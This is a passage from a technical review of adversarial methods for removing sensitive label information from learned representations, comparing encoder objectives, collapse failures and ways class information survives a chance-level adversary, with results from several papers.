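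Slavutsky and colleagues report results that fit this. Their data were points on a rolled-up sheet (a "Swiss roll"). They labelled each point by which half of the sheet's length it lay on, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. They then varied the weight of the adversary's loss and estimated how much information each code held about the label.

| Weight of the adversary's loss | Label information in z | Label information in s |
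|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.049 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 0.051 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| 6 | 0.007 | 0.045 |
| 8 | 0.000 | 0.050 |

The same estimator gave 0.055 for a perfect class code. Up to a weight of 4, therefore, z held nearly all the label information and s held none, so the adversary had no apparent effect. The information moved from z to s between weights of 4 and 6. Someone who tried only weights of 2 and 4 would have concluded that the method does not work. The table does not report variation between runs, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

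Feutry and colleagues varied λ on three data sets. On Pen-digits, the adversary's accuracy in identifying the writer fell steeply as λ went from 0 to 1 and more slowly after that. Accuracy in recognising the digit hardly changed, which suggests that recognising a digit requires little of the information that identifies the writer.

The other two data sets contained faces, with identity as the label to remove and facial expression as the information to keep. On FERG, which has about 56,000 drawings of six cartoon characters, raising λ to 3.5 lowered the adversary's accuracy from 99.97% to 63.63%, while accuracy on the expression fell only from 97.36% to 96.05%. Random guessing would identify the character 19.83% of the time, so the code still contained much of the identity information. At λ = 4.5, accuracy on both tasks fell to the level of random guessing.

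On JAFFE, which has only 213 photographs of ten women, no setting worked well. The adversary's accuracy fell from 44.59% to 21.62%, but expression accuracy also fell, from 39.19% to 25.68%. Feutry and colleagues attribute this partly to the small dataset and partly to a conflict between the tasks, because the features that show an expression also help to identify a face.

Smedemark-Margulies and colleagues ran the largest search over λ, using recordings of electrical activity in the brain. The task was to detect when a person had seen a target image, and the label to remove was the person and recording session. They tried 17 values of λ between 0.01 and 100, with 100 training runs for each value in each configuration, and tested on people who were not in the training set. They compared the adversarial classifier with two other kinds of auxiliary network. One of these learns to tell real pairs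 of codes and labels from shuffled pairs, and its output directly estimates the mutual information between code and label. After a fixed training period, both alternatives improved accuracy on new people over a wide range of λ, while the adversarial classifier helped less and in fewer settings. When they stopped training at the best validation score, the adversarial classifier helped only in a narrow subset of settings. These results suggest that an adversarial classifier needs a more careful search for λ than the alternatives, but they measure only accuracy on the main task, so they do not show which method left the least label information in the code.

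The adversary's loss is a poor guide for choosing λ, since it can rise because the adversary has not adapted to changes in the encoder. Training a new classifier after freezing the encoder gives a better comparison between values of λ.

### Collapse

The encoder seems to have collapsed on FERG at a λ of 4.5. Pittaluga and colleagues explain why adversarial encoders are prone to collapse by comparing them with image generators. The generator in a generative adversarial network has to match a fixed target, the distribution of real images. An adversarial encoder has to make the codes of different classes match one another, and because it controls all of them, the simplest way to do this is to send every input to the same point.

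Their system had no decoder to prevent this. The encoder turned a 224 by 224 pixel photograph into a small three-channel image of 28 by 28, and the adversary used this image to predict whether the photograph showed a particular kind of place, such as an army base. To keep the encoded image informative, they used batch normalisation to give each of its numbers a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the data. Batch normalisation shifts and rescales activations using their mean and variance over a batch of examples.

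Normalising only the last layer was not enough. The encoder's inner layers used rectified linear units, which output zero for any negative input. Training sometimes drove the inner weights to zero, or the biases (constants added to each unit's input) to large negative values, so the units gave the same output for every image. Rescaling the final layer can't restore differences that an earlier layer has erased, and further training can't restore them either, because almost no gradient passes through such units.

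Ordinary batch normalisation in the inner layers leaves another way out. In a convolutional network, it computes one mean and variance for each channel over all the images in the batch and all positions in the image. An encoder can satisfy it with a fixed pattern, bright in one corner and dark in another, that is the same for every image. Convolutional layers treat all positions alike, but they can detect the padding at the image's border and so produce such a pattern. Pittaluga and colleagues closed this route by normalising each position separately, so that the variance had to come from differences between images. They also removed the biases. They then trained four versions of an encoder meant to hide army bases:

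| Normalisation in the inner layers | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Every output violated the variance constraint |
| Ordinary, without biases | 75% of outputs had zero variance |
| Per location, with biases | No output had zero variance, but 90% had a variance below 0.5 |
| Per location, without biases | The outputs satisfied the constraint |

The last version also trained stably in all their other experiments. Its drawback is that each position's statistics come only from the images in the batch, so they used large batches of 128. If z is a plain vector of, say, 16 numbers, ordinary batch normalisation already treats each number separately, so the distinction matters only in the convolutional layers before z.

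An encoder could satisfy the variance constraint without keeping much useful information, for example by copying one fact about the image into every output. One of their encoders, trained to hide airfields, kept its variance but lost much of the other content. A classifier recognised car showrooms with 95.8% accuracy from the original photographs but only 56.5% from the codes, where guessing would give 50%. When they also rewarded the encoder for helping a second classifier recognise chosen kinds of places, accuracy on those places was almost always high. A decoder similarly rewards the encoder for keeping information, but about more than the chosen kinds of places.

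Slavutsky and colleagues strengthen that incentive with two decoders. One rebuilds the input from both codes, and the other rebuilds it from z alone. If z collapsed to a constant, the second decoder could only output the same average example for every input, whatever s contained.

### Classifying the code or the decoded image

So far the adversary has taken z itself as input. Xiang, Gu and colleagues (2021) argue in *DisUnknown* that this makes training unstable because the encoder can rearrange its codes. Suppose the encoder's last layer and the decoder's first layer are both linear. If the encoder multiplies every code by an invertible matrix M, and the decoder first multiplies by M⁻¹, the rebuilt images and the label information in z stay the same. But the codes move, and the adversary has to learn them again. This is the swap of thin and thick codes on a larger scale, and the reconstruction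 loss doesn't penalize it.

Decoded images can't move around in this way, because the reconstruction loss ties them to real ones. Xiang and colleagues therefore have the adversary classify images that the decoder makes from z. But the decoder also needs a class code, and it is hard to choose which one to give it. If it gets the true s, the image shows the true class, as it should, and the adversary can predict the label even if z contains no class information.

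Xiang and colleagues found that using a neutral class code instead, such as the average over all classes, lets label information escape detection. They give an example from 3D Shapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which the floor, wall and object each have one of ten hues. Their network arranged the codes for the ten hues in a circle, so the average lay in the middle, where no real hue has its code. The decoder can distinguish such a code from the real ones and output a malformed image that the adversary cannot classify. The encoder can then leave the label in z without penalty, and the decoder can still use it when it rebuilds images with ordinary class codes.

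They solve this by picking a random label, independent of the input, and giving the decoder its code. In the digit example, the decoder might receive the z of a seven and the class code of a three. The adversary must then classify the original digit as a seven from the resulting image. The random label carries no information about the original digit, so any success must come from information in z. The decoder also receives these class codes during ordinary reconstruction, so it can't easily detect when its output is going to the adversary.

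To test stability, Xiang and colleagues trained three versions on images of chairs, with the chair's model as the label and its rotation as the content of z. Every 10,000 iterations they measured how far the codes of the test images had moved. The codes moved less when the adversary was given decoded images instead of codes. Changing the encoder's loss so that it could not grow without limit also helped. This is evidence of steadier training, but a steady code can still contain class information. Their main score for separation can miss that information because it is computed from one number of the code at a time. It would give a perfect result for the exclusive-or code described earlier, where the class can be determined only from the two numbers together.

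Classifying decoded images has its own weakness, because it can miss label information that remains in z. An image made from z and a random label can't contain more information about the original label than z does, and it may contain less. Since the decoder trains with the encoder to defeat the adversary, it could learn to ignore the label information in z when it generates images, leaving that information in z but not in the images the adversary sees. Two features of DisUnknown work against this. It penalises the total amount of information in z, which discourages the encoder from keeping anything the decoder doesn't use. The formula for its training objective also gives the adversary both images and codes, although the text describes an adversary that looks at images instead of codes.

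Slavutsky and colleagues avoid having to choose a class code by classifying the images that their second decoder makes from z alone. If z contains nothing about the label, the best this decoder can do is blend the classes. In one experiment, each digit appeared once without its red channel and once without its green, and the label recorded which was missing. With some labels flipped, only their method consistently produced digits in a mixture of the two colours. When trained to remove the label "wearing glasses" from photographs of celebrities, it produced every face with a hint of glasses.

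Their adversary is usually simple, often just a linear classifier on the decoded image. They acknowledge that it can detect only part of the label information in z, but argue that this is acceptable because raising a lower bound on the mutual information also raises the mutual information. However, the encoder is trained to lower the mutual information, and lowering a lower bound does not guarantee that. Blended colours are also weak evidence, because the decoder is trained against the adversary too and could blend them while z still contains the label information. The estimates for the Swiss roll are better evidence because they measure the label information in z directly, and it fell to zero at the highest weight.

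They also tried an adversary that reads z directly, on the Swiss roll and the coloured digits. The results were similar but took much more tuning. They suggest that the decoded image gives a steadier signal, because their encoder outputs a distribution and each z is a random sample from it. Decoding can be slow, though. On the celebrity photographs, their method took 110 seconds per pass through the data, against 75 for the slowest alternative.

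The better input for the adversary also depends on how z will be used. If people will see only the decoded images, it is enough to train the adversary on those images. If z itself will be published or passed to another program, the adversary should take z as its input, because z can still contain class information even when the images don't.

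## Choosing what the encoder should make the adversary predict

Training the encoder to raise the adversary's loss makes the adversary's predictions worse, but does not push them toward any particular output. Several methods keep the adversary as it is and train the encoder with a different loss, which specifies what the adversary should output given z.

Let q_k be the probability that the adversary gives to class k, π_k the frequency of class k, and K the number of classes. The adversary always trains to lower −log q_y, where y is the true label. The encoder lowers the reconstruction loss plus λ times one of these:

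| Objective | Encoder's loss for one input | Lowest when |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the adversary's loss | log q_y | q_y approaches 0 |
| Flip the adversary's prediction (two classes) | −log(1 − q_m), where m is the class it currently favours | both probabilities are 1/2 |
| Uniform target | −(1/K) Σ log q_k | every q_k is 1/K |
| Frequency target | −Σ π_k log q_k | every q_k is π_k |

If the adversary always played its best response, all four losses would be lowest for the same codes. The best response is to output the true probabilities p(y|z), which average to the class frequencies over the data, whatever z contains. For a given code, each loss is then a convex function of these probabilities, once averaged over the labels that occur with that code. Because the mean of the probabilities is fixed, the average of a convex function of them is lowest when they don't vary. Each loss is therefore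 lowest when p(y|z) is the same for every code, which means that z is independent of the class.

The choice matters because a real adversary lags behind the encoder, and the encoder's gradient treats the adversary as fixed.

### Maximising the adversary's loss

The adversary's loss has no upper limit. It is 4.6 nats (units of entropy based on natural logarithms, each about 1.44 bits) when the adversary gives the true class a probability of 1%, and 9.2 nats at 0.01%. The encoder is rewarded much less for a code with no class information. With two equally common classes, the adversary's best response to such a code has a loss of only 0.693 nats.

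A higher loss also doesn't always mean less leakage, as the swapped codes for thin and thick strokes showed. If the current adversary gives the wrong class a probability of 99% for every image, its loss is 4.6 nats, but reversing its answers gives every label correctly. Pittaluga and colleagues object to maximising the loss for this reason.

The size of the gradient is also a problem. Under this objective, the encoder lowers the adversary's raw score for the true class, and the gradient on that score has size 1 − q_y. This is close to zero when the adversary is confidently right, which is when the encoder most needs to change, and close to its maximum when the adversary is confidently wrong and lowering the score further achieves nothing. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017) warn in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* that the adversary often learns quickly at the start of training,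 so the encoder's gradient vanishes. Feutry and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an unbounded loss produces very large gradients. With a softmax, the gradient on each raw score never exceeds 1 in size, so very large gradients can arise only if the networks' weights are large too.

Image generators commonly use inverted labels to avoid the vanishing gradient. With inverted labels, the encoder minimizes −log of the probability that the adversary assigns to the wrong class. The gradient is then strong when the adversary is right, and the loss cannot fall below zero. But the loss is still lowest when the adversary is confidently wrong. Tzeng and colleagues explain that this leads to oscillation when the codes of both classes can move, because the adversary can respond to a successful encoder by reversing its predictions. Inverted labels work in their own system because they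 freeze the codes of one domain and train a second encoder to match them. An encoder for z usually has no fixed codes to match.

Ganin and Lempitsky also tried swapping the labels and saw no significant improvement over gradient reversal. Maximising the adversary's loss is still a standard formulation, and *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) gives it as the objective of domain-adversarial networks.

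### Flipping the current prediction

Pittaluga and colleagues check which of two classes the adversary gives the higher probability, and train the encoder as if the other class were the true label. If the adversary gives 90% to "army base", the encoder lowers that probability, whether or not the photograph shows an army base. Once it falls below 50%, the encoder raises it. The loss is therefore lowest at 50/50, so training does not reward the encoder for making the adversary confidently wrong.

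They compared this with inverted labels in two experiments. One encoder had to hide whether a photograph showed an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and another had to do the reverse. Half the images in each task belonged to the category, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After training, they froze each encoder and trained a fresh classifier on its codes until its accuracy stopped improving.

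| Category to hide | Encoder's loss | Adversary during training | Fresh classifier on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army base | Inverted labels | 51.1% | 84.3% |
| Army base | Flipped prediction | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| Airport terminal | Inverted labels | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| Airport terminal | Flipped prediction | 53.6% | 73.5% |

In both experiments, inverted labels left much more class information in the codes, as measured by fresh classifiers, even though they had looked slightly better during training. For airport terminals, the encoder trained with inverted labels removed little more class information than blurring the photographs did. A fresh classifier scored 86.9% on the blurred photographs.

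Encoders trained with flipping also left information about the hidden category in their codes. A fresh classifier found army bases 15 points more often than guessing would, and airport terminals 23 points more often. Classifiers needed between 1 and 4.5 million updates to find the hidden category in these codes, while classifiers trained on the original photographs passed 90% within 20,000.

The difference in the army base result is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the comparison covers only two pairs of encoders, with no figures for variation between runs. Pittaluga and colleagues write that maximising the adversary's loss was also inadequate, but give no figures for it. They did not test a uniform target.

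Comparing flipping with a uniform target would have been useful, because with two classes the uniform target also has its lowest loss at 50/50. If the adversary gives its favoured class probability q, flipping pushes that class's score down with strength q, which is always at least 1/2. The uniform target pushes with strength q − 1/2, which fades as the prediction approaches 50/50. Flipping may therefore keep overshooting 50/50 in small steps, while the uniform target can settle there.

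Flipping is hard to use outside this setting. With more than two classes, a prediction has no single opposite. With two classes of unequal size, the loss still pushes the adversary's predictions towards 50/50, but an adversary should no longer predict 50/50 from a code without class information.

### Uniform target or class frequencies

The uniform target works with any number of classes. Zheng and Sun use it to keep identity out of z, so they train the encoder to make the adversary give each of C people a probability of 1/C. The uniform target is correct only if the adversary's training data contains the same number of examples of each class.

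Suppose there are three classes with frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The entropy of the labels is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.802 nats.

A uniform prediction has a loss of ln 3 = 1.099 nats. An adversary kept at this prediction can therefore always lower its loss by at least 0.297 nats without using z, by adjusting the constants added to its three raw scores until it outputs the class frequencies.

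The table shows both networks' losses when z contains no class information.

| Adversary's output | Adversary's loss | Encoder's loss, uniform target | Encoder's loss, frequency target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 1.099 (lowest) | 1.099 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.802 (lowest) | 1.423 | 0.802 (lowest) |

With the uniform target, no output gives both networks their lowest loss. When the adversary outputs the class frequencies, the encoder can lower its loss by moving its codes to wherever the adversary's output is more even. The adversary then readjusts, and the encoder moves the codes again. This cycle stops only if the adversary's output does not depend on z at all, because then no gradient reaches the encoder. With the frequency target, both networks reach their lowest loss together when z is independent of the label and the adversary outputs the class frequencies, so training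 can settle there.

The chase doesn't necessarily put class information back into z, because the codes of all three classes can shift together. But it gives the encoder a gradient unrelated to leakage, and this gradient competes with the reconstruction loss.

A uniform output on these data is also a warning sign. The adversary's loss equals H(y|z) plus a penalty, D, for wrong probabilities. Predicting 1/3 for every class gives a loss of ln 3 ≈ 1.099, and H(y|z) cannot exceed 0.802, so D must be at least 0.297. An adversary that has settled at this output is therefore undertrained and provides little evidence that z is free of class information.

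Gong, Liu and Jain (2019), in *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, used a uniform target to remove gender, race and age from features that identify faces. They chose it because a uniform distribution has the highest entropy. But they also note that demographic groups in face collections are often unequal in size, in which case the uniform target does not match the data. They then trained two-layer classifiers on the finished features:

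| Label | Ordinary face features | Features after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Gender (two groups) | 95.27% | 73.36% |
| Race (four groups) | 89.82% | 61.79% |
| Age (six groups) | 78.14% | 49.91% |

The method clearly removed a lot of information, but how much was left is harder to judge because Gong and colleagues do not give the chance levels. They also did not try another target, so the experiment does not show whether the mismatch mattered.

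Class-balanced sampling makes the uniform target correct. If the adversary trains on equally many examples of each class, every class has frequency 1/K in its training data, so the frequency target and the uniform target are the same. Balancing does not change the definition of independence, because whether p(z|y) is the same for every class does not depend on how common the classes are. However, it repeats images from rare classes more often, which makes them easier for the adversary to memorise. In the three-class example, each image of the rarest class would appear seven times as often as each image of the most common class.

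If the adversary's loss weights class k by w_k, the target should be proportional to w_k π_k. The target must match the data and weights that the adversary trains with. Balancing the batches but keeping 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 as the target creates the same problem in reverse, because the adversary can then lower its loss by 0.324 nats without using z.

### Matching the frequencies for every input

The encoder should make the adversary output the class frequencies for each input, not just on average over a batch. These two conditions are easy to confuse in code, where they differ only in whether the program averages before or after comparing the predictions with the target.

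A loss that compares the adversary's average prediction with the class frequencies can be zero, the best possible value, even when z identifies the class completely. Suppose a batch of ten images has seven from the first class, two from the second and one from the third, and the adversary predicts every label correctly with certainty. Its predictions are (1, 0, 0) seven times, (0, 1, 0) twice and (0, 0, 1) once, so their average is exactly (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the same as the class frequencies.

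To see how large the error can be, suppose a slightly less certain adversary gives 98% to the true class and 1% to each of the others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the class frequencies to its average prediction is about 0.0004 nats. If the program computes the divergence for each image and then averages, the result is 1.327 nats.

A well-trained adversary's average prediction is uninformative, because p(y|z) averages to the class frequencies whatever z contains. Springenberg (2015), in *Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Learning with Categorical Generative Adversarial Networks*, trains a good classifier on unlabelled images by rewarding confident predictions on each image and equal use of K categories overall. Together, these two terms estimate the mutual information between the images and the predicted categories, which the classifier maximises. Predictions can therefore be as informative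 as possible even when their average is balanced. For artificial images, on which the classifier should be uncertain, Springenberg instead raises the entropy of each prediction separately.

A correct implementation of the frequency target compares each row of predictions with the target before averaging:

```
target = class_frequencies                 # for example [0.7, 0.2, 0.1]
log_q  = log_softmax(adversary(encode_z(x)))    # one row per input
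loss   = mean over inputs of ( -sum over classes of target * log_q )
```

The frequencies should come from the adversary's whole training set, because frequencies in a single batch fluctuate too much. If a class makes up 10% of the data, about 35% of random batches of ten contain no example of it.

### Comparing the adversary with a guess

Feutry and colleagues use the class frequencies in a different way. They argue that the encoder should raise the adversary's loss only to the level of a predictor that cannot tell the classes apart. To do this, they compare the adversary's usual loss, L_adv, with

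L_freq = average over inputs of −Σ π_k log q_k.

L_adv is the adversary's loss on the true labels, and L_freq is the loss the same predictions would have on labels drawn at random from the class frequencies. The encoder minimizes the loss on its useful task plus λ|L_freq − L_adv|.

Subtracting one loss from the other gives

L_freq − L_adv = average of Σ (1[y=k] − π_k) log q_k = Σ Cov(1[y=k], log q_k),

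where both sums run over the classes and 1[y=k] is 1 if the label is k and 0 otherwise. Each covariance measures whether the adversary tends to give class k a higher log probability when the label really is k. If the adversary makes the same prediction for every input, log q_k never varies and every covariance is zero. This is true of any constant prediction, including the class frequencies, a uniform distribution or 98/1/1. The result requires π_k to be the share of class k among the same inputs that the losses average over. On a small batch with different shares, a constant prediction can give a difference above or below zero.

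The adversary's own training, not the difference, therefore determines which constant prediction it makes, and the best constant prediction is the class frequencies. So this method has the same equilibrium as the frequency target, although the encoder's loss is different.

When the adversary plays its best response, the difference equals the mutual information between z and the label plus the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from π to p(y|z). Both terms are zero only when z and the label are independent. In the earlier example of thin and thick strokes, the difference is 0.194 bits and the leakage is 0.091 bits. With a weaker adversary, a difference of zero is weaker evidence of independence, because a positive covariance for one class can cancel a negative one for another, or the adversary may be using features of z unrelated to the label.

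The absolute value prevents the encoder from lowering its loss by making the adversary confidently wrong. With two equally common classes, L_freq − L_adv is −2.30 nats if the adversary always gives 99% to the wrong class, and +2.30 nats if it always gives 99% to the right class. Taking the absolute value makes the encoder's penalty the same in both cases.

The paper prints this objective twice, adding λ times the absolute difference in equation 12 but subtracting it in equation 15. Equation 12 matches the paper's description of training, in which the adversary's loss is brought closer to that of random guessing and the encoder must reduce it if it rises above that level. Minimising equation 15 as printed would drive the two losses apart, so anyone reimplementing the method should use the plus sign.

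Feutry and colleagues report that their early experiments with an objective like Ganin and Lempitsky's were unstable and gave a poor trade-off. They then changed both the loss and the update schedule, so their results do not show how much the new loss helped on its own.

With this method, the adversary still identified the character in the FERG drawings with 63.63% accuracy, against 19.83% for guessing. This may understate the leakage, because the encoder trained against this same adversary. Feutry and colleagues do not report training a fresh classifier on the frozen encoder's codes.

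### Maximising the adversary's entropy

The encoder can also be trained to make the adversary uncertain, by maximising the entropy of its predictions. *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (Roy and Boddeti, 2019) illustrates this with two predictions for an image of the first of three classes, (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33). An encoder that maximises the adversary's loss scores the same on both, because both give the true class a probability of 0.33. But the first prediction still gives the third class a higher probability than the second class. Its entropy is 1.014 nats, compared with 1.099 for the uniform prediction, so an encoder that maximises entropy scores higher with the uniform one.

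Maximising the entropy H(q) of the adversary's prediction q is equivalent to minimising KL(q‖U) = log K − H(q), where U is the uniform distribution over the K classes. Zheng and Sun's uniform target is equivalent to minimising KL(U‖q) instead. Both divergences are zero when q is uniform, but their gradients differ when the adversary is confident. If the adversary gives one of two classes 99%, the gradient with respect to the difference between the class scores has magnitude 0.49 for the uniform target and only 0.045 for entropy. Maximising entropy can therefore suffer from vanishing gradients early in training, much as maximising the adversary's loss does.

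Maximising the entropy of the adversary's predictions has an advantage near the solution. Roy and Boddeti analysed a small game in which the encoder, the adversary and the classifier for the useful task each had one weight. With the useful classifier's weight fixed at zero, the encoder and adversary circled the solution when the encoder maximised the adversary's loss, but converged when it maximised entropy.

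The two-class example in the previous section shows why. There the codes were +e and −e, and the adversary multiplied them by a weight, a. When the encoder maximises the loss, a small step changes e by about −ηa/2, which can carry e past zero and swap the two classes' codes. When the encoder maximises entropy, e changes by about −ηa²e/4. Since a² is never negative, a small step always shrinks e towards zero, whether the adversary is right or wrong. The uniform target gives the same step near the solution.

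*Implicit Feature Reweighting for Label-Free Graph Generalization* (2026) analyses a similar kind of "confusion" training, in which the encoder is trained to make the adversary uncertain about which environment an example comes from. Its model of this training assumes that the adversary is linear, that the adversary's weights stay roughly constant, and that updates act directly on the code. The model predicts that training shrinks the code along the direction that best separates the environments and leaves perpendicular directions unchanged. The paper's actual method uses a non-linear adversary that keeps retraining, and the model is presented as an approximation checked by experiment, not a theorem.

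Maximising entropy also has a practical advantage, because the encoder's update does not use the sensitive label. Roy and Boddeti point out that the encoder can therefore learn from examples whose sensitive label is unknown or should be withheld from it for privacy reasons. Flipping, the uniform target and the frequency target share this advantage, but maximising the loss and Feutry and colleagues' method do not.

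Like the uniform target, maximum entropy assumes equally common classes. Roy and Boddeti show in their first theorem that the best adversary outputs the true class probabilities given the code, and these must average to the class frequencies. With frequencies of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the best adversary therefore cannot output 1/3 for every class, whatever the encoder does. Roy and Boddeti also prove that when the sensitive label is independent of the useful one, the best encoder makes the adversary output a uniform distribution. This seems to hold for any class frequencies, but the proof lets the adversary's probabilities take any values, including ones the best adversary cannot output.

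Roy and Boddeti tested their method by freezing the encoder and then training new classifiers on its output. They used photographs of 38 people lit from five directions, and the label to remove was the direction of the light. When the encoder was trained to maximise the adversary's loss, a new classifier could predict the direction with 57% accuracy. Maximising the entropy of the adversary's predictions instead lowered this to 40.2%. Accuracy on the person's identity was 89% in both cases. Guessing would give 20% if the directions were equally common, so a good deal of information about the lighting probably remained.

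On census records, new classifiers predicted gender with 67.7% accuracy when the encoder had been trained to maximise the adversary's loss, and 65.5% when it had been trained to maximise the adversary's entropy. About two-thirds of the people in these records are men, so both figures are close to the accuracy of always guessing "man", and accuracy near that level is a poor measure of leakage.

However, *Domain Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that gradient reversal generally worked better across its tasks than a uniform target for training agents that have to work in unfamiliar visual settings, although the uniform target also helped. The experiment measured how well the agents performed in new settings, not how much information their codes contained about the old ones, so it does not contradict Roy and Boddeti's results on leakage. It does suggest that a more principled target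 will not always improve the final application.

### Targets that depend on the input

A uniform target treats all mistakes alike, so an encoder can make progress by getting the adversary to confuse either similar classes or very different ones. Klein and Nabi (2025), in *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training*, want the encoder to concentrate on similar classes. For each input, their "focal entropy" divides the classes into a small group of N_s that resemble the input and a larger group of N_d that do not. Every class within a group has the same target probability, which is much higher in the similar group.

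The system has two codes, like the two-branch systems described earlier. One corresponds to z and keeps the useful information, and the other absorbs the sensitive label. The main test used CIFAR-100, which contains small photographs of 100 kinds of object in 20 broader groups of five. The encoder had to keep the broad group, such as "flowers", and hide the specific kind, such as "tulips". Klein and Nabi set N_s to 5.

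Their formula gives each similar class a probability of N_d/(N_s² + N_d N_s), which is 0.19 here, so the five similar classes get 95% of the probability and the other 95 share the remaining 5%. This contradicts their statement that the target divides the probability equally between similar and dissimilar classes. To speed up computation, they replace the combined target with separate uniform targets within each group.

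Accuracy on the broad group was 82% with focal entropy and 70% with ordinary entropy. Classifiers trained afterwards identified the specific kind with 16% accuracy in both cases. Klein and Nabi give 1% as the ideal, but no method could reach that while keeping the broad group, because someone who knows the group can guess the kind correctly one time in five. A code that reveals the group with 82% accuracy therefore allows about 16% accuracy on the kind. By this measure, the focal entropy code gave classifiers almost no help beyond identifying the group. The same calculation gives 14% for ordinary entropy, so it left slightly more information about the kind than necessary and also lost more of the useful information.

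The second test used photographs of celebrities, with identity as the label to hide and N_s set to 16. Accuracy on attributes such as smiling was 90% with either kind of entropy. Accuracy on identity was 6.1% with ordinary entropy and 0.7% with focal entropy, and using a classifier with about twice the capacity raised the focal entropy result only to 0.9%. Guessing the identity would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

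These two comparisons are good evidence that the choice of target can matter, because they change only the kind of entropy. Klein and Nabi's other comparisons are less informative. On their remaining data sets they set N_s to the total number of classes, which leaves no dissimilar group and turns focal entropy back into ordinary entropy. Any improvement there must come from another part of the system. Klein and Nabi also list 57% for Roy and Boddeti's method on the lighting test, but Roy and Boddeti report 40.2%.

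Focal entropy is not suitable when z should be fully independent of the label. A well-trained adversary could match the CIFAR-100 target for every image only if z encoded which five classes each image resembles. With 100 equally common classes, z would then contain about 2.65 of the 4.61 nats of label information. Keeping this information is reasonable when the useful task requires the broad group anyway.

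*Adversarial Invariant Feature Learning with Accuracy Constraint for Domain Generalization* (Akuzawa, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2019) also uses a target that varies between inputs, but takes it from observed frequencies. In one example, the data are recordings from wearable sensors, the useful label is the activity, and the label to remove is the wearer. Some wearers have no jogging recordings, so knowing that a recording shows jogging already rules them out.

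For a jogging recording, Akuzawa and colleagues therefore train the encoder to make the adversary output each wearer's share of the jogging recordings, found by counting. The encoder lowers the Kullback–Leibler divergence from these shares to the adversary's output, while the adversary trains on the true labels as usual. This target allows z to reveal as much about the wearer as the activity does. If every wearer did each activity equally often, the shares would be the same for every activity, and the method would reduce to the ordinary frequency target.

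## Why class signal can survive an adversary that guesses at chance

An adversary that does no better than guessing has a loss of about H(y), the entropy of the labels. Substituting this into the earlier equation, I(z;y) = H(y) − L_adv + D, gives I(z;y) ≈ D, where D is the gap between the adversary's predictions and the best predictions possible from z. The same loss can therefore occur when z has no class information and the adversary is good, or when z still has class information that a poor adversary fails to use.

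An adversary can miss class signal in several ways, each shown here with an example small enough to check by hand. Unless stated otherwise, the examples have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, so guessing is right half the time and the labels have an entropy of 1 bit.

### Codes that keep moving

Suppose z is a single number that starts equal to y, and the encoder flips the sign of z after every update of the adversary. The adversary has one weight, w, and gives class +1 a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−wz)). Since w starts at 0, the adversary initially gives each class a probability of 1/2 for every input.

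With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises w to 0.05. The encoder then swaps the signs, so the adversary gives the true class a probability of only 48.8%, and its next step takes w back to about −0.001. The encoder swaps the signs again, which makes the new w wrong too. Over many rounds, w comes to alternate between about −0.025 and 0.025, and the loss always stays within 0.03 nats of the loss from guessing at chance. Yet z contains the full 1 bit of class information in every round. Once the encoder is frozen, a single labelled example is enough to read the class of every input from z.

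The adversary's accuracy in this example is 0% just after each swap, which is easy to notice. A real code has many numbers. If they change at different times, the adversary is right about some inputs and wrong about others, so its accuracy can stay near 50%.

One remedy is to train the adversary on old codes too. *TEMPER* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) does this to remove gender or ethnicity from the codes a face recognition system stores. Each adversary update uses one batch of current codes and one batch from a memory of earlier ones. Suppose the encoder alternates between writing the class in the first number of z and writing it in the second, with the other number at zero. An adversary trained on both kinds of code can learn to predict the class from the sum of the two numbers, which still works when the encoder moves the class from one to the other.

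The memory helps less against swapped signs. A z of +1 means class +1 in all the current codes but in only half of the stored ones, so the best possible accuracy on the mixture is 75%, not 100%. TEMPER also gives no direct evidence that the memory matters. Öztürk and colleagues credit TEMPER's advantage over earlier methods to its starting point and a loss term that preserves identity.

### Codes the adversary cannot read

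Now let z = (a, ay), where a is +1 or −1 at random, independently of the class. This is the first section's exclusive-or code in different notation.

| Class | a = +1 | a = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| y = +1 | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| y = −1 | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) |

The codes average (0, 0) in both classes, so no linear classifier can lower its cross-entropy by using them, as the first section explained. Neither number alone gives any information about the class, but their product is a²y, which equals y because a² = 1.

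No linear classifier beats chance here on cross-entropy, but some do on accuracy. A line that separates the corner (1, 1) from the other three points and assigns those three to class −1 is right 75% of the time. An adversary trained on cross-entropy instead settles at zero weights, where it passes no gradient to the encoder, so nothing pushes the encoder to change the code.

Two rectified linear hidden units are enough to solve this case, because they can compute the absolute value of z₁ + z₂, which is 2 for class +1 and 0 for class −1. An encoder can make the class harder to detect by adding a second random sign, b. In the code (a, b, aby), any two of the three numbers are independent of the class, but all three together determine it.

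Something similar happens in real face codes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) applied LEACE, the linear erasure method described earlier, to codes of celebrity photographs from four encoders. It scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance. On the data used to fit the erasure, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 for every attribute and encoder. On new data, linear classifiers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, and small non-linear networks between 0.863 and 0.903. LEACE doesn't use an adversary, but it reduces even a perfectly trained linear adversary to chance on the fitting data, so these figures show how much class information such an adversary can miss.

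The strength of the classifier also matters in smaller ways. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) studied networks that compress images for transmission over a noisy channel. It tested the same trained encoders twice, the second time with a wider and deeper classifier trained for ten times as many epochs.

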